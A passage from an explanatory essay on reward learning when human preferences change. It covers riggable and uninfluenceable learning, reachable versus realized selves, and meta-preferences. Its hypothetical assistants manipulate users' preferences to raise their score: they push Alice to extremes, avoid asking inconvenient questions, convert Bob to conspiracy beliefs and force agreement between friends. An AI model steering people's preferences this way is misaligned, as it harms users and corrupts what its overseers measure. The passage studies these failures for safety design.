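DPI's selection rule has a similar bias, although it doesn't change anyone's preferences. If an assistant were unsure whether Alice's weight on health was 0.9, 0.7 or 0.2, the best meals under those weights would score 4.5, 4 and 6.4. The rule would select 0.2 as her weight because it allows the highest score. The pull towards equal weights limits this bias, but it isn't based on what Alice wants either.

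Switching policies doesn't by itself give a system an incentive to change the weights. Alegre and colleagues train each policy for one weight vector, as if that vector were permanent, so no policy gains by changing it. The incentive appears when training rewards the system for satisfaction across a period in which the weights change. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how easily a designer can let the learned system choose the weights. A trained module resets the robot's weights as conditions change, with a penalty on abrupt shifts. This is sensible for a robot balancing a load, but if the weights were a person's, the design would need some protection against the assistant choosing weights because they are easier to satisfy.

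### Learning the weights without steering them

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define the protection formally. They consider an agent that learns its reward function and maximizes it at the same time. A learning process $\rho$ gives each reward function $R$ a probability, based on the complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule $\eta$ such that, for every history,

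$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h, \xi).$$

Here $\mu$ ranges over the environments the agent might be in, and $\xi$ is its prior belief about them. The environment alone determines how likely each reward function is, so the agent's actions can reveal the right one but can't affect which one is right.

A weaker condition requires only that the agent cannot shift the average. The process is unriggable if, from any point on, the expected reward function is the same under every policy. With feature weights this becomes simple, because averaging reward functions means averaging their weights. Unless some features are redundant, the condition is that

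$$\mathbb{E}[\,w \mid h_m, \pi\,] \text{ is the same for every policy } \pi,$$

where $h_m$ is the history so far and $w$ is the weight vector that the process finally settles on.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banking goal is easier to satisfy.

| What the child expects | Uninfluenceable? | Unriggable? |
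|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | No | Yes |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | No | No |

In the middle case, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But if the parents disagree, the child's career depends on which one the child asks.

In a grid-world version of the story, a riggable agent that knew its mother would say "banker" still walked over to ask her before collecting the money, because only her answer could fix its goal. The detour cut its reward from 9.9 to 9.5. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking and collected the money while its goal was still formally uncertain. By its own calculation it earned 4.9, but by the doctor's reward function it earned −0.1. An assistant would have the same reason not to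 ask Alice if it suspected her answer would be inconvenient.

Unriggability rules out the soothing messages, since they lower the expected weight on health from 0.9 to 0, but it does not rule out every manipulation. Another message might make Alice care only about health with probability 0.9 and only about taste with probability 0.1. Her expected weight on health is still 0.9, so the process is unriggable if nothing else the assistant does can shift that average. Yet by randomly pushing her to one extreme or the other, the assistant raises its expected score per dinner from 4.5 to $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 8 = 5.3$.

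Suppose instead that Alice was single-minded all along, the assistant didn't know in which direction, and the message was a question. The probabilities and the score of 5.3 would be the same, and asking would be what a good assistant does. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, over a large enough set of possible environments, with the same expected reward functions and hence the same best policies. We therefore cannot tell from the assistant's behaviour whether it discovered Alice's weights or created them. It could only have discovered them if they already existed, and when a person's preferences really do change, sometimes they did not.

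To make the learning process uninfluenceable, the designers must therefore tie the weights to a fact that the assistant cannot alter. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a reward function written in an envelope. The first specifies the function someone wrote an hour ago, which the agent can't tamper with. The second specifies the function someone will write in an hour, which the agent can tamper with by writing it itself. The third specifies the function someone would have written in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on, which the agent can't influence either. For Alice, the first instruction corresponds to initial reward and the third to natural-shifts reward, and both have the drawbacks already seen in Derek's case.

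Tying the weights to such a fact also conflicts with the reason for switching policies, which was to let people change their minds while the system is running. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process humans can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want Alice's current weights to count have to accept some riggability and contain it by other means, such as limits on influence or policies that don't take future switches into account.

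### A concern that is not on the list

Suppose Alice reads about factory farming and begins to care how the animals she eats lived. Two burgers can have the same health and taste scores but come from animals that lived very differently. Every weight vector gives these burgers the same total, so the assistant cannot represent her new preference, however many policies it has prepared. Alegre and colleagues' guarantee covers all weights, but only on the listed features. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) states more generally that the method approximates values well only when the reward is a linear combination of the given features.

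The assistant might not notice. When Alice refuses a beef burger, it can only infer that she now cares more about health, so it might offer her a salad with factory-farmed chicken. Harland and colleagues hope that the review process will point to objectives missing from the model. One sign would be a mismatch between the model and her choices that no change of weights removes. Hayes and colleagues give an example of adding a missing objective, in which traffic planners treat pollution as one objective until a map shows high levels around a school, then add a separate objective for sensitive areas. After an objective is added, however, the old coverage set no longer covers the full list, and in Alice's case the stored totals don't record how any animal lived.

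## When the agent can create new preferences

Alice came to care about farm animals by reading about them. Her assistant could have had the same effect by recommending the article, and its own action would then have given her a standard that the designers never listed. When the objectives are selves and the system's actions decide which selves exist, a fixed list can fail in three separate ways:

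- The list may leave out a self whom nobody foresaw.
- Different policies may produce different selves, so that no single set of selves judges them all.
- The system may raise its score by producing a self who is easy to please.

A complete list of possible selves would fix the omissions, but designers would still have to decide whether a self who never comes to exist should count.

### An option that creates a self

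Suppose a system has two options. Under option A, a person stays as they are. Under option B, they change, and a second self follows the first. Each self scores each option as a whole:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First self (exists either way) | 10 | −20 |
| Second self (exists only under B) | 85 | 90 |

A self is reachable if some available option could bring it about, and realized if it actually occurs. Both selves are reachable here, but the second is realized only under B. Four plausible rules give these results:

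| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over reachable selves | 95 | 70 | A |
| Total over realized selves | 10 | 70 | B |
| First self alone | 10 | −20 | A |
| Unanimity, with A as the default | – | The first self objects | A |

As in ParetoUD, unanimity means that the system departs from the default only if no self objects. If B were the default, the second self would object to A, so the system would choose B.

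The two totals differ because of the 85, which is the second self's score for an option under which it never exists. Let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be the two selves' scores. Counting all reachable selves favours B if

$$U_2(B) - U_2(A) > U_1(A) - U_1(B),$$

while counting only realized selves favours B if

$$U_2(B) > U_1(A) - U_1(B).$$

The right-hand side is the first self's loss from the change, which is 30 in both cases. With the reachable total, we compare this loss with how much the second self prefers the option that creates that self, which is 5 points. With the realized total, we compare the loss with the second self's whole score of 90.

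The reachable total protects the first self in this example, but it does the opposite for Bob. Over ten steps, constant influence costs original Bob 1,100 points compared with inaction. Converted Bob prefers constant influence by 2,000 points but scores it only 1,000. If both Bobs count whether or not they exist, influence wins by 0 to −900. If only realized Bobs count, inaction wins by 100 to 0. The system therefore converts original Bob because of a complaint from a converted Bob who would otherwise never exist. (Each Bob here scores all ten steps. Under real-time reward, where each scores only the steps at which he exists, the system converts him after all.)

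### A third self who likes everything

Now add an option C, which creates a third self instead of the second:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First self | 10 | −20 | −50 |
| Second self | 85 | 90 | 60 |
| Third self | 500 | 500 | 510 |

Suppose the designers gave the first and second selves equal weights before anyone thought of the third. The weighted scores are 47.5 for A, 35 for B and 5 for C, so the system chooses A. The third self has no weight, and treating the missing weight as zero is a decision to ignore the self who would have to live with option C.

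A total over realized selves includes the third self automatically, and C wins with 460 points, against 70 for B and 10 for A. C wins because the third self gives at least 500 points to every option, even though it prefers C to the alternatives by only 10 points and both of the other selves rank C last. The totals over reachable selves are 595, 570 and 520, which favour A, because the third self then adds at least 500 points to all three scores.

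The reachable total has a different weakness, because it can depend on options that the system never takes. If the third self scored B at 540 instead of 500, the totals for A, B and C would be 595, 610 and 520, and the system would choose B. If the engineers then removed option C, the third self would no longer be reachable, the totals for A and B would return to 95 and 70, and the system would choose A. A more persuasive system can reach more selves, so an upgrade could change its choice between two options it already had.

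Becoming easier to please isn't always bad. Carroll and colleagues mention the philosopher Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences, which people acquire without intending to, and a model by the economist Douglas Bernheim and others in which people choose the preferences they expect to bring them the most utility. Someone who learns to enjoy a quieter life after an injury has become easier to please, and few would call that harmful. It would look worse if an assistant had caused the change because contented users raised its score, even though the third self's scores could be the same in both cases.

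### Where the missing selves come from

In Carroll and colleagues' analysis, $\Theta$ contains every reachable self by definition. In practice someone has to compile the list, and Carroll and colleagues sketch a procedure for doing so. The designers recruit many different people, group those in the same cognitive state, and run a reward-learning technique on each group. They then use records of how people changed to estimate which states lead to which.

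The procedure assumes that different people can share a cognitive state, that they change in the same ways, and that the sample covers every state. For a common change, such as becoming a parent, designers could ask many people who have been through it. They can't do this for a self that nobody has been before, which a new technology could well produce.

Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people form many of their preferences while acting and choosing, which is a further reason to doubt that a complete list could exist in advance. After a choice, for instance, people often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their preferences were weak to begin with. An assistant that offers Alice a choice between two dinners may therefore help create the preference it then records.

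Some economists would deny that Alice has gained a new preference. George Stigler and Gary Becker, whom Carroll and colleagues discuss, argued in 1977 for explaining behaviour without assuming that tastes change. On that view, Alice may always have cared about animals and merely learned a fact about farms. The list of selves would then be much shorter, but each entry would need far more detail, because the designers would have to know how Alice's lasting preferences respond to facts she hasn't yet encountered.

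The dated vector has one entry per day, and whichever self exists on day 40 fills the fortieth entry, so even a self nobody foresaw has an entry. A system could record that self's judgement once the self arrived, but it would still have to plan before then.

### Making room for the unforeseen

Decision theorists face a similar problem with probabilities. In the standard Bayesian account, new information rules possibilities out, and an event with probability zero can never regain a positive probability. This account doesn't describe someone who discovers a possibility they had never thought of. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of Columbus, who could not have included a new continent among the possible results of his voyage.

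Karni and Vierø build the set of possible states from the available acts and their possible results. A state of the world assigns one result to each act, so two acts with two possible results give four states. Discovering a third possible result raises the number to nine. Suppose a decision maker gave each of the original four states a probability of 25%, and now gives the five new ones 40% in total. Karni and Vierø prove that, under their axioms, the original states keep their relative probabilities, so each falls to 15%. If the decision maker later ruled out all five new states, ordinary Bayesian updating would return each original state to 25%, which explains the paper's title.

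Their theory doesn't determine the 40%. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't determine a person's initial probabilities either.

Designers could treat weights the same way when they discover a self. The first and second selves would keep equal weights, and the third would get some share $v$ of the total. If every reachable self scores every option, the system chooses C only if $v$ is above about 81%. If only realized selves score, about 11% is enough. The theory doesn't specify $v$, so the value of $v$ can determine whether the system creates the third self.

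The parallel also fails for one of the axioms, which states that a discovery doesn't change how decision makers rank gambles over results they already knew about. This is reasonable for designers who learn that a third self is possible, but usually false of the person who becomes that self, because they may now rank familiar things differently.

Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to discoveries that also rule out some of the old possibilities. The set of selves can shrink too, for example when a system changes someone irreversibly. If designers then removed the earlier self's weight, the system could stop that self's objections from counting by making the change permanent. Designers would therefore have good reason to keep a weight for a self who can't return.

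Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, consider a decision maker who expects surprises. They add a result called "none of the above" and give it a utility, low for someone who fears the unknown and high for someone excited by it. Their example is a choice between an established drug and a new one that may have unforeseen side effects. Suppose the old drug works for 60% of patients and fails for the rest, while the new one works for 75%, fails for 15% and has an unforeseen effect on 10%. If success has utility 1 and failure 0, the old drug has an expected utility of 0.6 and the new one $0.75 + 0.1u$, where $u$ is the utility of the unknown. Only someone whose $u$ is below −1.5 would prefer the old drug.

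Designers could likewise add an entry for "some other self" and give it a low value, so that the system avoids actions likely to change people in unforeseen ways. This is probably the most practical protection against omissions, but it would discourage welcome changes as much as unwelcome ones. The designers would also be setting that value from their own fear or hope, since the new self's judgement isn't available yet.

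Designers might have to revise the entry in either direction after each discovery. Karni and Vierø note that exploring the Earth left fewer regions unknown, while discovering the structure of DNA made people aware of how much else they didn't know. Finding one unlisted self could similarly persuade them that there are many more.

### Whether absent selves should count

Economists face a similar problem when parents choose how many children to have, because the choice also determines whose welfare there is to compare. *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth* (Golosov, Jones and Tertilt, 2007) extends Pareto efficiency to such cases with two definitions, P-efficiency and A-efficiency, which differ in how they treat potential people who are not born. Both are closely related to the ordinary definition when the number of births is not a choice.

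They also prove a version of the first welfare theorem, under which competitive markets lead to efficient outcomes, for a type of model in which parents care about their children's welfare. A person planning their own life may care about their later selves in much the same way. An assistant that decides for them need not give any of their selves more weight than its score requires.

Selves also differ from unborn children in a way that matters here. An unborn child has no opinion of a world without it, but $R_\theta$ scores even a life in which the person never enters the state $\theta$. Designers can use that score, ignore it or replace it:

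| Whose scores count | Choice between A and B | Choice among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| All reachable selves | A | A |
| Only realized selves | B | C |
| Only selves who exist under both of the options being compared | A | A |
| Only selves who would exist under the default, A | A | A |
| All reachable selves, with a score of 80 for any option under which a self is absent | A | C |

If the system counts only the selves that exist under both options, it doesn't have to guess what absent selves would think. In this example, only the first self exists under both, so its preference determines the choice. But the rule ignores selves who exist under only one option, even if they would suffer under it. If the first self scored B at 11 and the second scored it at −1,000, the system would choose B. Derek's case is like this because his unhappy self exists only if the assistant makes him a poet.

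Comparing options in pairs can also lead in a circle. Suppose an assistant can guide Taylor through two of three careers, and stuck Taylor doesn't mind which of these plans it follows:

- Plan 1: cook, then gardener
- Plan 2: teacher, then cook
- Plan 3: gardener, then teacher

Each later self wants its own career to come first. The cook appears in plans 1 and 2 and prefers plan 1, the teacher appears in plans 2 and 3 and prefers plan 2, and the gardener appears in plans 3 and 1 and prefers plan 3. Every plan therefore loses to another, even though the selves who judge any given pair never disagree.

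Natural-shifts reward counts only the selves who would exist under the default. This prevents such circles, because the same selves evaluate every plan. It also gives no weight to unhappy Derek, who would not exist if the assistant did nothing.

Someone who doubts that an absent self's score means anything can replace it with a neutral value $n$. Option A then scores $10 + n$ and option B scores 70, so the system creates the second self only if $n$ is below 60. With three options, the scores are $10 + 2n$ for A, $70 + n$ for B and $460 + n$ for C, so the system creates the third self unless $n$ is above 450.

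Such a high value would block almost every other change too. Suppose the first self scored option B at 20. The first and second selves would then both prefer B to A, but with only those two options and an $n$ of 450, A would win by 460 to 110.

Each self could have its own neutral value, the point on its scale at which existing is no better or worse than never having existed. The third self's 500 could then count as unremarkable. But someone would have to find that point for each self, and choice data can't locate it because they don't reveal the level of a self's scores. Setting the neutral value to 0 gives the realized total, and setting it to the absent self's own score gives the reachable total, so choosing between those two rules also means choosing a neutral value.

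The judge could also be someone no policy can create, such as the ideal observer philosophers have proposed, who is fully informed, impartial and calm. The system can't gain by turning someone into this observer, and the observer's standard doesn't depend on what the system does. Carroll and colleagues note that adding unreachable selves to $\Theta$ would not affect six of the eight objectives they compare. The exceptions are ParetoUD, where the new self gets a veto, and privileged reward, whose designer may pick an unreachable self as the only judge.

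An ideal judge might settle the choice between A and B by scoring them 20 and 30. But no such person can exist, so the designers can't use a reward-learning technique to learn those scores and would have to supply them.

### Bob and Diana in one model

Bob's and Diana's examples are mathematically identical, so none of these rules can distinguish them. If the agent counts every reachable self, it converts Bob and nudges Diana to exercise. If it counts only realized selves, with each scoring all ten steps, it leaves both of them alone.

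Carroll and colleagues combine the two examples into one, in which chance decides at the start whether the system deals with Bob or Diana. If it should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, any general rule gets one of them wrong. They acknowledge that nudging Diana could be paternalistic, because she may have good reasons for not wanting anyone to bother her.

Carroll and colleagues point out that designers can choose a rule to suit a small example. But a social media feed may influence its users' hobbies, travel plans and politics no matter what it shows, and its designers can't examine each case and choose a rule for it.

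### Creating agreement

The third self was easy to please because it gave high scores to everything. Using only rankings would remove the high scores, but a system could still gain by changing what people want.

In *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, Parkes and Procaccia (2013) model a group that makes repeated decisions while its members' preferences change. Each state of their MDP is a preference profile, which records everyone's current preferences. A policy picks an alternative for each profile, so it works like a voting rule. Parkes and Procaccia use principles from voting theory to restrict which policies are permitted, and give algorithms that find the best policy under several such restrictions.

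A model of this kind can list every possible profile as long as the alternatives are fixed. If two people each rank three alternatives, there are 36 profiles. A fourth alternative would raise the number to 576, much as a new result enlarges the set of states in Karni and Vierø's theory.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the best policy in Parkes and Procaccia's model may begin with actions that everyone dislikes, if those actions make the members' preferences agree. Suppose two friends eat together ten times, and a system chooses one dish for both of them, earning a point for each friend who gets their favourite. One prefers curry and the other pizza, so it can earn one point per dinner, or 10 in total. But a single dinner of plain rice, which neither likes, would make both of them prefer curry from then on. If the system serves rice first, it earns nothing at that dinner and two points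 at each of the other nine, or 18 in total.

Kulkarni and Neth would accept such a sacrifice for long-run welfare. But the 18 points aren't evidence that the friends enjoy the later dinners more, because the system earns the same score whether the pizza lover has come to enjoy curry or has simply given up on pizza. If the two members were instead one person's conflicting motives, the same objective would reward a system for ending the conflict in whatever way was quickest.

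### Preferences about one's own changes

Bob and Diana might be able to show how their cases differ by telling the system which changes they would welcome. Tired Diana may not want a nudge but still wish she were someone who exercised. Original Bob presumably doesn't wish he were a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call such wishes meta-preferences, a term Kanwal and Tran also use for their five constraints.

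The DR-MDP can express a meta-preference only indirectly, for example through a low score for the action that causes the change. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one self to another as well. The reward function of a self $\theta$ could then take the form

$$R_\theta(s_t, \theta_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}),$$

where $\theta$ is the self who judges, and $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$ are the selves who exist before and after the step.

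Suppose tired Diana still gives −100 to the nudge itself but adds 120 for becoming energized. The nudge is then worth 20 to her, compared with 10 for being left alone. Energized Diana also prefers the nudge, so over a single step even a unanimity rule would allow it. If original Bob subtracts a further 50 for becoming a conspiracy theorist, his objection gets stronger. The two examples no longer have identical rewards, so one rule can treat them differently. But the designers would have to make sure that Bob's original −100 didn't already include his dislike of the change.

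Meta-preferences can also cover selves that nobody has listed. People can ask a system never to change them by deceiving them, or never to make them lose interest in their children, without knowing which selves are possible. The system could apply these conditions to any new self it became able to bring about. It would still have to predict what that self would be like, but the designers wouldn't need to assign that self a weight in advance.

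But a system can change meta-preferences too. The content that converts Bob may also make him glad of his conversion. He would then object to the conversion beforehand and approve of it afterward, and the designers would again have to choose between the two views. They could ask which meta-preferences he would like to have, but the system might change those as well, and so on without end.

Carroll and colleagues summarize a reply by the economist David George, who bases a person's welfare on second-order preferences, or preferences about what to want. George argues that most changes affect only first-order preferences. Even when second-order preferences change, he thinks welfare can still be judged as long as the two kinds don't change in tandem. Diana could meet this condition because, when she was tired, she already wanted to be someone who exercises. Bob would fail it if he came to believe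 in conspiracies and to approve of believing in them at the same time. A system that gained from its users' approval would have an incentive to change both kinds of preference together.

Asking about meta-preferences may also help create them. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate instead of its death rate, although the probabilities were the same. Similarly, a person's answer may depend on whether an assistant asks if they would like to become more ambitious or if they would mind becoming less content. The wording is likely to have an especially strong effect on people who have never considered the change.

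Even a sincere and stable answer may have little authority. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who doubted that anyone can decide rationally about a change to the self, because the change also alters the basis for judging the decision. If she is right, tired Diana's wish to become energized is evidence of what tired Diana wants, and designers who defer to that wish are still choosing one self to judge for both.
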